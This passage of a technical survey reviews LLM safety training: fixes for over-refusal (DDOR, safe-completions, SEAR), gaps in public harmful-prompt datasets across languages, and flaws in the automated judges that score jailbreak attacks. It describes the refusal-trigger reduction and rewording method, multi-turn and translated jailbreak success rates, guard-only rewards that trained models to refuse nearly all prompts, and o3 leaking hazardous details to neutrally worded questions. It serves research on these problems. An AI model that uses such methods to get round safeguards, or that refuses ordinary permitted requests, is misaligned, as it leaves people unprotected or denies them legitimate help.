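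The scoring makes these results look better than they are. A "safe partial" answer counts as acceptable on every prompt, as does a refusal on harmful prompts and a full answer on benign ones. A model that gave only careful partial answers would therefore score 100% on both kinds of prompt, and FalseReject's fixed pattern trains something close to that. Someone who asked which cleaning products to keep apart might then get a correct answer surrounded by warnings about poisoning people. The smaller gain on OR-Bench also suggests that part of the improvement is specific to FalseReject's style of prompt, although the harmful prompts in the hard set make that comparison less reliable.

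### DDOR finds the phrase and rewrites the prompt

DDOR borrows delta debugging, which programmers use to shrink an input that crashes a program. It splits a refused prompt into blocks and removes one at a time. If the model still refuses what is left, DDOR continues with the shorter version. If every removal ends the refusal, it tries smaller blocks. It stops when removing any single remaining piece would make the model answer. This takes about 14 queries per prompt.

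DDOR reduces the prompt "How do I kill a Python process running in the background?" to the word "kill". It then has GPT-4o replace that word with "terminate", and the model answers. In 994 refused prompts from OR-Bench's hard set, the phrases that triggered GPT-5's refusals all had some connection to safety, most often to illegal activity or cybersecurity. Alarming wording therefore still caused refusals in a leading model from 2025.

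Across six models, these small edits ended 86% of refusals on XSTest and 52% on OR-Bench's hard set. Rewriting the whole prompt ended 83% and 64%, but it changed the prompt's meaning more on OR-Bench. RASS, which retrains the model instead, did worse on most of the open models. On the hard set, it ended only 7% of refusals for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the repair is safe because a harmful request keeps its meaning and the model will still refuse it. They didn't test this, because their repair experiments used only prompts labelled benign. By the experts' count, more than a third of the hard set may be harmful, so some of the repairs there probably led a model to answer a request it had rightly refused. A developer would need to check that a prompt is harmless before repairing it, which is the same judgement the model got wrong.

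DDOR does not change the model's weights, but the phrases it finds could also guide data collection. If a model refuses because of "kill", the developer can add harmless prompts containing that word to the training data. DDOR already combines such phrases into new test prompts, and GPT-5 refused 73% of the 962 made for it. Zhou and colleagues did not train a model on such prompts, so it is unclear how much they would help.

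### Safe-completions judge the answer instead of the request

With all these remedies, the model still either answers a prompt or refuses it. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), a growing body of work instead trains models to give safe answers that are also informative. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the version of this that OpenAI adopted for GPT-5. They found that o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, gave full technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material when the question sounded neutral, but refused outright when a request for the same facts sounded slightly more suspicious.

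The SFT stage follows deliberative alignment, except that the model chooses between three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without operational details, or a refusal with reasons and alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores how well the answer keeps to the safety policy, $s$, and another scores how helpful it is, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

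OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but not a tutorial. A tutorial might have $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.1, and an overview with advice on protecting a car might get 0.6. If the reward were the sum of the two scores instead of their product, the tutorial would get 1 and the bare refusal 1.1, so training would only slightly favor the refusal. Helpfulness also includes indirect help, so a refusal that gives a good explanation or a safer alternative can get a decent reward.

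OpenAI trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions. It also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated responses to 2,000 real prompts about illegal behaviour:

| Comparison | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
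| Matched model, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The matched pair is good evidence that a model can become more helpful without becoming less safe, but weaker evidence about needless refusals. In OpenAI's automated grading of that pair, helpfulness rose greatly on malicious prompts, where the new model explained itself and suggested alternatives instead of refusing curtly. The gains on benign and ambiguous prompts were small.

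GPT-5 also refused 66% of OR-Bench's hard set in Zhou and colleagues' tests, a higher rate than four of the five other models. Some of those prompts deserved a refusal. For others, GPT-5 may have started with "Sorry" and then helped with part of the request, which a yes-or-no refusal detector could count as a refusal.

### Guards as rewards

A guard's blindness to needless refusals does more damage in reinforcement learning than in filtering. A filter can only choose among responses that the teacher has written, while reinforcement learning makes the model search for whatever scores best. The Qwen team showed this with Qwen3-4B, using only harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. In one run, a response earned 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the trace and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The other run used a hybrid reward. With $w$ for the score from a separate model of helpfulness, it was

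$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10, w) & \text{if the trace or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5, w) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ w & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The test had 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts. Two other models judged safety, so that Qwen3Guard did not grade its own work. The last column is the share of wins on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness:

| Qwen3-4B | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard |
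|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking, before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Without thinking, guard only | 99.7% | 100% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Without thinking, hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| With thinking, before training | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| With thinking, guard only | 99.7% | 100% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
| With thinking, hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* doesn't specify whether the guard-only model's 96.6% refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts or only the 210 benign ones. If it covers only the benign prompts, the model refused nearly all of them. If it covers all the prompts, the model refused about 2,135. At most 2,000 of those refusals were correct responses to harmful prompts, so the model also refused at least 135 benign prompts, or 64% of them.

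The hybrid model refused far less, but it was also less safe. The larger judge rated its answers safe 13 to 16 percentage points less often than the guard-only model's, while WildGuard's ratings of the two models barely differed. The hybrid reward also penalises refusals of harmful prompts, which pushes the model to redirect the person instead, and some of those redirections may have included harmful information. With thinking, the hybrid model's score on GPQA, the science test, also fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

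*Don't Walk the Line* (2025) found that a guard-only reward gradually led a small model to refuse nearly everything, but larger models improved even without a reward for helpfulness, at least according to a language model judge. Model size may explain the difference, or the larger models may have started with better answers to choose from. A developer with a small model has good reason to include a penalty for refusing.

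### SEAR rewards the trace and the answer for opposite things

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, think that reasoning models refuse too much because they decide early and then use the reasoning trace to justify the decision. They train SEAR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to explore the harmful reading of a request before it answers. On harmful prompts, training rewards the trace tokens for harmful content, up to a cap, and the answer tokens for safety. On harmless prompts, it rewards the whole response for helpfulness. A tenth of the harmless prompts come from OR-Bench.

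Keeping the two rewards separate was essential. When the researchers added them into one score for the whole response, the traces became more and more harmful, even for ordinary requests, and the answers to those requests got worse.

Kim and Kumar measured safety as the share of jailbreak attacks that failed, and compliance as the share of harmless prompts answered in XSTest, FalseReject and a third test. They summarise the two axes, $S$ and $C$, by the quadratic mean:

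$$\sqrt{\frac{S^2 + C^2}{2}}$$

SEAR scored 0.930, against 0.892 for the same model rewarded only for safe answers and 0.909 for TARS-7B, an earlier and much larger safety-trained model. This summary score is a poor measure of balance because it favours models that do much better on one axis than the other. SEAR's score could mean 93% on both axes, or 100% on one and 85% on the other. A model that refused everything and never failed on safety would still score 0.71.

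The researchers also built an SFT baseline from the same starting model and prompts. A model without safety training wrote the harmful first part of each trace, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then redirected the reasoning toward safety and wrote a safe answer. The baseline did worse than SEAR, especially against jailbreaks. That fits the finding by Zhang, Loye and colleagues that a model fine-tuned on traces that consider complying with a jailbreak sometimes complies itself. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a low reward whenever it fails to turn back, while SFT only shows it traces that turn back successfully.

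SEAR's method would be hard to combine with a guard that screens reasoning traces, since the guard would reject the reasoning that the method rewards. The method is also risky wherever people can read the trace.

### When a developer may accept more false alarms

Some needless refusals are a reasonable price for preventing severe harm. Suppose a request is malicious with probability $p$, that helping a malicious person does damage $H$, and that refusing an honest one costs $B$. If the model can only answer or refuse, refusing is better when

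$$p > \frac{B}{B + H}$$

If helping with a malicious request does as much damage as 99 needless refusals, the model should refuse any request with more than a 1% chance of being malicious. Near that threshold, 99 of every 100 refusals would be needless, but the policy would still be right. The damage, $H$, could be far larger for help with a biological weapon.

Yuan and colleagues accept that a model that can only comply or refuse faces this choice in biology, but a partial answer can lower $H$ while still giving honest people some help. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, their matched safe-completion model was as safe as the one trained to refuse, and its safe answers scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Among GPT-5's unsafe answers to these prompts, 15% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 43% for o3. But a partial answer depends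 on the model's ability to identify which details are dangerous, so a developer may sensibly prefer a flat refusal where one mistake could be catastrophic.

This argument supports caution in proportion to the harm. It doesn't justify refusing to kill a Python process, or the accidental bias a guard adds. That bias depends on the guard's mistakes and has little to do with how dangerous a subject is. A developer who wants extra caution about weapons could run a guard such as Qwen3Guard in strict mode on that category and in loose mode on the rest, and separately remove refusals of prompts known to be harmless.

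## 2024–2026: What the public prompt collections leave out

A model trained on a balance of refusals and helpful answers can still fail on kinds of request that its training prompts didn't cover. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open text datasets on language model safety from June 2018 to December 2024. About 70% of them appeared in 2023 or 2024, but this overstates the growth in new prompts, because 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their entries from older ones, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023.

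| Feature | Datasets, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| English only | 113 |
| Chinese only | 10 |
| English and at least one other language | 16 |
| Open-ended questions or instructions | 88 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 24 |
| Written by hand, mostly by the researchers | 70 |
| Built only for testing | 112 |
| Built from good responses, for training | 6 |

Language models, usually versions of GPT-3.5, generated all the entries in 21 of the 102 datasets from 2023 and 2024. Very few datasets record ordinary people using a chatbot. The review also includes datasets on social bias and moral values, so only some of its 144 datasets could supply harmful prompts for SFT.

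### One set of prompts, reused for four years

The prompts that Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote for HH-RLHF are a good example of reuse. Ghosh and colleagues drew on them for Aegis 2.0, and NVIDIA then used Aegis 2.0 to train both chat models and guards:

| Year | Dataset or model | What it took from earlier data |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | HH-RLHF | Nothing; crowdworkers wrote the prompts |
| 2025 | Aegis 2.0, also called Nemotron Content Safety v2 | Prompts from HH-RLHF and three other collections |
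| 2025 | Nemotron Safety Guard Dataset v3 | Aegis 2.0, with translations into eight languages |
| 2025 | Nemotron 3 Nano, a chat model | Harmful and safe prompts from Aegis 2.0 |
| 2026 | Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra, chat models | Nano's sources, which NVIDIA translated for Ultra |
| 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, a guard | Nemotron Safety Guard Dataset v3, its second-largest source |

The model card for NVIDIA's intermediate guard *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) lists its training data as Aegis 2.0, translations of Aegis 2.0, and text from two Mixtral models. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes another NVIDIA guard, which reasons before giving its verdict and was also trained on Aegis 2.0.

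Other groups use the same pool of public prompts. The 1,000 SFT prompts in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) came from WildJailbreak (400), Aegis 2.0 (300) and SafeEdit (300).

A new dataset made from old prompts has the same gaps as those prompts, and a developer who combines five such datasets may overestimate their coverage.

### Requests that are harmful without sounding so

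In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench rely heavily on words that announce a bad purpose, such as "steal" and "hack", and on phrases about not getting caught. They argue that people who want to cause harm rarely write like this, but they base that on earlier descriptions of attacks and did not compare the prompts with a sample of real ones.

The collections also contain near-duplicate prompts. More than 45% of AdvBench's requests closely matched another request, with a similarity of 0.95 or more, and over 11% had an almost exact copy. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems. Golchin and Wetter intended this as a lenient comparison, since maths problems aren't expected to be as unusual or as carefully crafted as real attacks. HarmBench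 had less duplication, with 16% of its requests duplicated at the looser threshold.

Lookalike prompts such as those in XSTest correct only half of this problem. They show a model that alarming words can be harmless, but not that ordinary words can be harmful:

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds alarming | AdvBench, HarmBench | XSTest, OR-Bench, FalseReject |
| Sounds ordinary | Few public prompts | General instructions |

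If 30,000 of the 45,000 safety examples for Nemotron 3 Super had harmful prompts, and 5% of those prompts sounded ordinary, there would be 1,500 such prompts among more than seven million SFT examples, or about one in 4,700. A model could learn to answer every prompt that sounds ordinary with little increase in its loss. Yuan and colleagues saw this behavior in OpenAI's o3, which gave dangerous details when a question sounded neutral and refused when it sounded suspicious.

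WildJailbreak partly fills the gap because its jailbreaks disguise harmful requests, but their elaborate wording is itself a warning sign. TechHazardQA comes closer to filling it, with questions that are indirect or ethically ambiguous. It existed only in English until *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) translated it into seven other languages to study how safety varies between languages.

### Other languages and local norms

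In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) gave open models harmful prompts in English and eight other languages. NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter Llama Nemotron model, with reasoning off, answered 97% of the English prompts safely but only 67% of the others. For models with 27 billion parameters or more, the gap between English and the other languages was usually one to five percentage points, and Gemma 3 27B was slightly safer outside English. The gap in these languages is therefore mostly a problem for small models, at least when the prompts are adapted and translated and NVIDIA's own guard judges the responses.

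Less common languages have a more basic problem. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 datasets with material in Hausa, Swahili or French, and judged each language separately. Datasets that advertise a dozen languages often had little usable data in a particular one:

- Hausa had no self-harm data of any kind, even translated. In Swahili, it came only from translations that native speakers had adapted.
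- Neither African language had sexual-content data that native speakers had written. People often discuss both subjects indirectly, so a translation from English can miss how they would really ask.
- One Hausa test set has 986 prompts according to its paper, but the public release has 300.
- Four of the Swahili datasets share much of the same pool of tweets under different labels.

One pipeline in the audit handled Hausa and Swahili the same way, but its policy documents scored 93 for translation quality in Swahili and only 66 in Hausa. The developers released the Hausa documents even though their own minimum score was 70. Hausa dialogues scored 93, so the problem was in the formal text.

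The audit also covers a test in which models refused about 90% of harmful English prompts but only about 40% of Hausa ones. The test had 14 prompts per language, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

Swahili had native data on misinformation because of work on a particular election, while French had none, so scarce resources do not explain every gap. In the audit, one person rated each dataset's gaps, and three languages are too few to establish a general pattern.

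Translated prompts also leave out local norms, even when the translation is fluent. *ThaiSafetyBench* (2026) was built because multilingual safety sets often lack prompts that matter in a particular culture. For example, a remark about a monarch or a religious custom might be trivial in one country and a serious offence in another.

### Long conversations

In one 2023 study, about 83% of Swahili jailbreak attempts drew an unsafe response. Marx and Dunaiski ran a similar test in 2026. According to Onuoha and colleagues' summary of the results, newer commercial models resisted most single translated prompts, but attacks spread over several messages still drew harmful responses 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language.

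Onuoha and colleagues suggest that developers fixed the weakness that was easy to test. It fits their explanation that all the Hausa and Swahili conversations in their audit came from one synthetic, machine-translated dataset. But long conversations are risky in other languages too. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety testing, reports much higher risk from multi-turn attacks in general and from prompts that mix languages.

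Reuse may have made this gap worse. Anthropic's crowdworkers held whole conversations, but Inan and colleagues kept only the first message of each for Llama Guard, and Bianchi and colleagues extracted single questions. Such data contains harmful requests made in a single message but leaves out conversations that are alarming only as a whole, such as one in which someone asks about cleaning products, then ventilation, then a flatmate's sleeping hours.

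### Tool use

Most public harmful prompts ask for text, but an agent can also do harm through an action, such as a payment. One dataset in the audit, the Kiswahili part of an exercise by government AI safety institutes, tests such actions with 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. None of these tasks fit the audit's six harm categories, which include hate speech, self-harm and extremism. Someone who reads that a national institute tested a model in Kiswahili could therefore wrongly assume that the test covered self-harm. Kiswahili was also one of the three languages in which AI judges disagreed most with human judges. Onuoha and colleagues were not looking for tool-use tests, so their audit can't show how rare these tests are.

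Ordinary tool-use training does not cover attacks on agents. The tool-use tasks in *Nemotron 3 Nano* consist of 690 office tasks and about 1,000 banking conversations, and the reward depends on whether the model leaves the database in the correct state. NVIDIA added attacks on agents only in 2026, when it trained the agentic safety teacher for Ultra.

### Expert questions and harms without a category

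Public evidence is most limited on expert questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity whose answers have both good and dangerous uses. Röttger and colleagues found that TrustLLM, the broadest of the nine benchmarks they examined, did not test knowledge about chemical weapons. They excluded datasets for code-writing models from their review, so it provides little evidence on cybersecurity.

The Aegis 2.0 taxonomy has categories for guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances and malware, but none specifically for biological or chemical weapons, which suggests how questions about them get lost. A crowdworker could probably label an open threat to poison a town, but could not tell whether a technical answer about a laboratory method would work or whether it went beyond what a textbook contains. A guard model trained on that person's labels would have the same difficulty.

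Other harms are missing because nobody had listed them. Aegis 2.0 added categories such as manipulation and high-risk government decisions, based on descriptions its annotators wrote. Ghosh and colleagues report that giving the guard these finer categories also improved its safe/unsafe classification on other test sets. For Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, NVIDIA added economic harm, which includes predatory lending and market manipulation.

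A dataset can also include a category but have few examples of it. Ghosh and colleagues analysed the topics in WildGuardMix and found that child sexual abuse and suicide were poorly represented.

Some categories do not match how people in a country see harm. Annotators labelling hate speech in Hausa had an agreement of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Local fact-checkers in Kenya who applied a scale designed to compare countries reached only 0.13. Onuoha and colleagues attribute the low agreement more to the scale than to the annotators, which is reasonable, although the two groups also worked on different material.

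Röttger and colleagues point out that the collections also leave out vulnerable people who have no bad intent. Red-team prompts imitate attackers, so they reveal little about how a model responds to someone who is confused, grieving or unwell.

### Why the gaps persist

Some of the material missing from public prompt collections is illegal or unsafe to produce. In some countries, sexual text about children is itself a crime, and writing hundreds of realistic suicide messages could harm the writer. Limiting annotators' exposure to such text is sensible, but it leaves fewer people to check each label. Onuoha and colleagues note that this hurts small languages most, because they already have few annotators.

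Expert judgement is expensive, and people with the necessary knowledge of biology or Hausa slang usually have other work. Publishing the data is also risky. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* warns that attackers could use safety data to work out what a guard blocks and what it allows, or to train a model that produces harmful text. The best set of dangerous biology questions would also show attackers which questions to ask. A company that builds such a set has good reason to keep it private, so the gap in public data may persist even if some companies have closed it internally.

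### Translation with cultural adaptation

Joshi and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to fill the language gap without new human annotation. CultureGuard converts Aegis 2.0 into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai in four steps:

1. A language model separates prompts and responses tied to a particular culture from general ones. A question about how to rob a house is general, while a joke about an ethnic group is cultural. GPT-4o agreed with 95% of these decisions.
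2. Mixtral rewrites the cultural ones in English for the target country, changing names, festivals, food and the groups that people insult. The researchers chose Mixtral partly because it does not refuse to handle harmful text. Four models then vote on whether the new version is safe, and it stays only if the result matches the original label.
3. Google Translate translates everything.
4. The researchers translate the text back into English and discard it if a guard's verdict has changed. A language model also removes poor translations.

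With added synthetic jailbreaks, this produced 386,661 examples in nine languages, including English. The researchers trained versions of a guard on different parts of the data. The middle column averages F1 over eight tests, and the last one covers jailbreak prompts made in the same way as the synthetic training data:

| Guard's training data | Average F1 | F1 on synthetic jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
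| Aegis 2.0 in English | 64.2% | 66.7% |
| Translated | 81.7% | 86.8% |
| Translated and culturally adapted | 82.8% | 88.5% |
| The same, plus synthetic jailbreaks | 83.1% | 91.5% |
| The same, plus quality filtering | 84.2% | 91.8% |

Translation brought most of the gain, while cultural adaptation added about one point. Training on four languages worked nearly as well as training on twelve in an evaluation on a wider set of 17, so a guard seems to transfer much of what it learns between major languages.

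The small gain from adaptation may be partly due to the tests, several of which are translated English prompts. The method also keeps an adapted example only if its label stays the same, so it discards any request that is harmless in America but harmful in Thailand, the kind of example that would teach a guard about local norms. GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.7 out of 5, and the researchers found that some were superficial or left the text unchanged.

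Prompts from native speakers, which the Jais team used for Arabic, take longer to produce but suit this problem better.

### Synthetic prompts for scarce categories

NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety in June 2026, according to the model card, *nemotron 3.5 content safety* (2026). It used an eight-stage synthetic data pipeline, from collecting seed material to labelling the results, to produce examples that are scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to write. NVIDIA used the pipeline mainly for refusals and jailbreaks, but also for rare violations of its policy.

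Synthetic data is the smallest of the six sources in the guard's training mix. It made up about 10% of the previous version's mix, according to NVIDIA's post about that version, *Nemotron 3 Content Safety 4B*. That data included combinations that are hard to get from people, such as a harmless prompt and image followed by an unsafe response, and versions of human-written prompts in different dialects and tones.

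Generated prompts can easily add new combinations and wordings, but they tend to repeat ideas from their seeds and from the model that writes them. The CultureGuard results are consistent with this: adding 10,000 English jailbreak examples and their translations raised F1 by 3 points on jailbreak prompts from the same process, but by only 0.3 points on average across the other tests. The process was partly based on the method behind WildJailbreak, so it may also have reproduced some of that dataset's style. Human-written seeds and public crime data gave the model that wrote the prompts some outside material.

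Synthetic data has limited use for expert questions. A model without detailed information about a dangerous technique can't write a realistic question about it, and a model with that information may refuse. Either way, an expert still has to check the result.

Synthetic prompts can slow annotators down. NVIDIA asked some annotators to find photographs that matched generated prompts, while others wrote prompts for photographs they were given. The first group worked 25–30% more slowly because suitable photographs were hard to find.

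### Why a guard can't reveal the gaps

A guard in an SFT pipeline filters only the teacher's responses to prompts in the collection. If the collection has no Hausa prompts about self-harm, the guard has no such responses to reject, and its rejection rate doesn't reveal the gap.

Running the guard on held-out prompts from the same collection does not help. Suppose that a share $c$ of the harmful responses in real use are of kinds the collection covers, and that the guard's recall is $r_c$ on those and $r_u$ on the rest. Its overall recall is

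$$r = c\,r_c + (1-c)\,r_u$$

If $c$ is 70%, $r_c$ is 90% and $r_u$ is 40%, the guard catches 75% of harmful responses. But a test drawn from the collection would give 90%, because it measures only $r_c$. A larger test drawn the same way would only make that 90% estimate more precise.

Nemotron 3.5's scores also vary by test set. Its F1 is 97% on the culturally adapted prompts in a multilingual version of Aegis, but 72% on XSafety, a multilingual set with 14 categories, where it misses 44% of the harmful prompts. Some of those misses may reflect differences in policy, since XSafety has its own definition of harm. Three other guards missed between 49% and 62% of the harmful prompts in XSafety.

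The way CultureGuard selects its data may also inflate the 97%. If the adapted test prompts went through the same vote as the training data, the vote removed those where the voting models disagreed with the original label, leaving a set that is easier for similar models. Four of the five models tested, including PolyGuard, which was one of the voters, scored 11 to 15 points higher on the adapted prompts than on the general ones. The fifth, Qwen3Guard, was not a voter and scored only one point higher.

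## 2025–2026: How the trained models are tested and what the scores can show

Developers have to test the finished model because filtering the training responses is only worthwhile if the model behaves better as a result. A full evaluation measures how often the model gives unsafe answers to plain harmful prompts and to jailbreaks, how often it answers harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and its general skills before and after the safety training. *WildTeaming at Scale* covered all of these.

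Leaving out one measure can make a bad result look good. In one *Safety Mid-Training* experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had an ASR of 0% on three safety tests but refused 88% of XSTest's safe prompts.

### What the common tests count as a failure

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) contains 510 harmful tasks, 110 of which include an image. A model fails a task if its response carries it out. A classifier fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B scores the responses for most tasks, and a separate program checks whether responses reproduce copyrighted text. *HarmBench* fixes the response limit at 512 tokens because, under older keyword scoring, changing the limit alone could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%.

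StrongREJECT tests models with detailed questions whose answers can be checked. A language model scores each response from 0 to 1, giving refusals a zero and rating other responses on how convincing and specific they are. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable, so a response can comply with a harmful request and still be useless.

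WildGuardTest is the test split of WildGuardMix. Han and colleagues built it to test guards, but developers also give its prompts to chat models and use WildGuard to label the new responses. A response labeled harmful counts as a failure.

NVIDIA's safety recipe uses a program called garak to attack the model. Garak's detectors, which range from keyword searches to classifiers, check whether each attack worked. The recipe's score compares the model with an average, so it is not an attack success rate.

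Scores from different papers are often not comparable, even on the same test, because the papers may use different judges. Jiang and colleagues used Llama Guard to judge answers to StrongREJECT's questions, and *Safety Mid-Training* used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge for both HarmBench and StrongREJECT.

### How often automatic judges agree with people

Guard models' labels match human labels fairly often on ordinary test responses. WildGuard matched human labels on 91.7% of 120 responses in *Mood Matters* (2026). Llama Guard 3 matched them on 94.8% of 97 responses in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), and in all five errors it labeled a safe response harmful.

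In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six judges on 400 responses labelled by three people. HarmBench's classifier agreed with the human majority on 88.3% of the responses, and StrongREJECT's scoring method on 89.5%. JADES, which splits each harmful request into smaller questions and checks whether the response answers them, agreed most often, at 92.3%. However, the 400 responses came from the paper that introduced JADES, so the test may favour it.

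High agreement can hide many missed failures when failures are rare. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, had one person label 1,040 responses from two Llama chat models under an automated attack. Only 48 were harmful, so a judge that called everything harmless would have agreed with the annotator 95.4% of the time. The last column here follows from the paper's error counts:

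| Judge | Harmful responses missed, of 48 | Harmless responses flagged, of 992 | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 96.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 97.8% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 21 | 6 | 97.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 35 | 45 | 92.3% |

Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's classifier had almost the same overall agreement with the annotator, but HarmBench's classifier missed 44% of the harmful responses, compared with 6% for Llama Guard 3. Many of the responses it missed answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The results also depended on how the annotator defined harm. A response about weapons or hacking counted as harmful if it gave steps, even ones that would not work, while fake news had to be plausible enough to do harm.

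The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. The annotator found similar attack success rates for Llama 2 (4.2%) and Llama 3 (5.0%). HarmBench's classifier gave rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's service gave 3.5% and 7.7%, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

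Agreement is much lower on contested responses. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) deliberately included many cases where automatic judges disagreed, and Llama Guard matched people on 102 of 132 clear-cut responses (77%). In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), agreement between seven judges was 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.81 once the researchers removed the contested responses. A test built only from responses that judges agree on will therefore make the judges look better than they are.

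*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result. It collected human labels for 6,642 responses to harmful requests, most of them sent with some form of attack, and found that four judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced set. The judges would be more accurate on a normal test, because people labelled only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. The more useful finding is that, by the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of these flagged responses (22%) harmful.

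False alarms matter most for attacks that try many versions of a prompt and count any flagged response as a success, because with enough attempts the judge will eventually flag a harmless response. On one small model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

### Training and test prompts from the same collections

A model can also do well on a test because it trained on the same prompts. Public collections draw on each other so often that this can happen by accident. For example, Aegis 2.0 includes prompts from Do-Not-Answer, so a developer who trains on one and tests on the other may partly be measuring how well the model remembers its training prompts. Many of HarmBench's plain requests are modelled on older sets such as AdvBench, and some AdvBench prompts are also in Red-Team-2K, one of NVIDIA's training sources.

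To find overlap between the training and test sets, a developer can first look for prompts that are identical apart from punctuation and capital letters, then for prompts that share long runs of words. Finding reworded prompts requires comparing their meanings, as the K2 team did to remove duplicates. For jailbreaks, the developer can also compare the underlying requests, since two prompts can share a long story but ask for different things. The developer should then delete the matches from the training set, because deleting them from the test would make its scores hard to compare with other people's.

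For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues reserved 100 tasks for development and 410 for testing. They forbid developers from tuning on the test tasks or on any tasks with the same meaning. No similarity threshold can fully enforce this rule, because a reworded test task may fall just below the threshold.

Removing every matching prompt still leaves a shared style. *Safety Mid-Training* excluded all test examples from its training data, but some of its training prompts came from the same collections as two of its nine safety tests, WildJailbreak and BeaverTails. The table compares two versions of the 4-billion-parameter model. One had SFT on a standard mix of 10,000 examples, and the other had SFT on a much larger set that the researchers had built for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT:

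| ASR | Standard SFT mix | Mid-training data used for SFT |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 73.3% | 3.3% |
| BeaverTails | 18.3% | 17.7% |
| JailbreakHub, a separate jailbreak collection | 39.8% | 44.8% |
| Average of all nine tests | 27.9% | 20.1% |
| Average without WildJailbreak and BeaverTails | 22.8% | 22.8% |

The larger set raises the model's safety score by almost eight points over nine tests, but only because of the two tests that share a source with the training data. The model had become very good at refusing WildJailbreak's style of jailbreak but slightly worse at refusing other styles. A shared source doesn't guarantee a good score, though, because the standard mix also contained WildJailbreak prompts. The paper's main comparisons leave out the two tests that share a source.

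### One guard for the filter and the test

The choice of judge matters even more if the same guard also filtered the training data. In the earlier example, WildGuard filters 10,000 responses and leaves 9,056, of which 326 (3.6%) are unsafe. If the developer ran WildGuard on those 9,056 again, the measured unsafe share would be zero, because WildGuard gives the same text the same label.

A model trained on these responses writes new text, so the guard will catch some of its failures. But the unsafe examples it learned from are all of kinds that the guard tends to miss. Suppose that, before safety training, 12% of a model's answers to test prompts are unsafe, and that the guard can recognise two thirds of them. Training removes most of the recognisable failures and none of the others:

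| Unsafe answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds the guard recognises | 8% | 1% |
| Kinds the guard misses | 4% | 4% |
| ASR according to the guard | 8% | 1% |
| True ASR | 12% | 5% |

Judged by the guard's labels, training would appear to have removed seven eighths of the failures, when it had removed a little over half. If training led the model to give more of the harmful answers that the guard misses, the measured ASR could fall while the true ASR rose.

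NVIDIA's safety recipe uses NVIDIA's own guard to judge responses on one test set and WildGuard on the other. NVIDIA does not say which guard, if any, filtered the training responses, so either judge may also have been the filter.

If NVIDIA's own guard did the filtering, WildGuard would be a useful check because another organisation trained it on different labels. It could catch errors specific to NVIDIA's guard, but would be less useful for catching errors that come from the two guards' overlapping training data. WildGuard can also miss harmful responses that contain signs of refusal.

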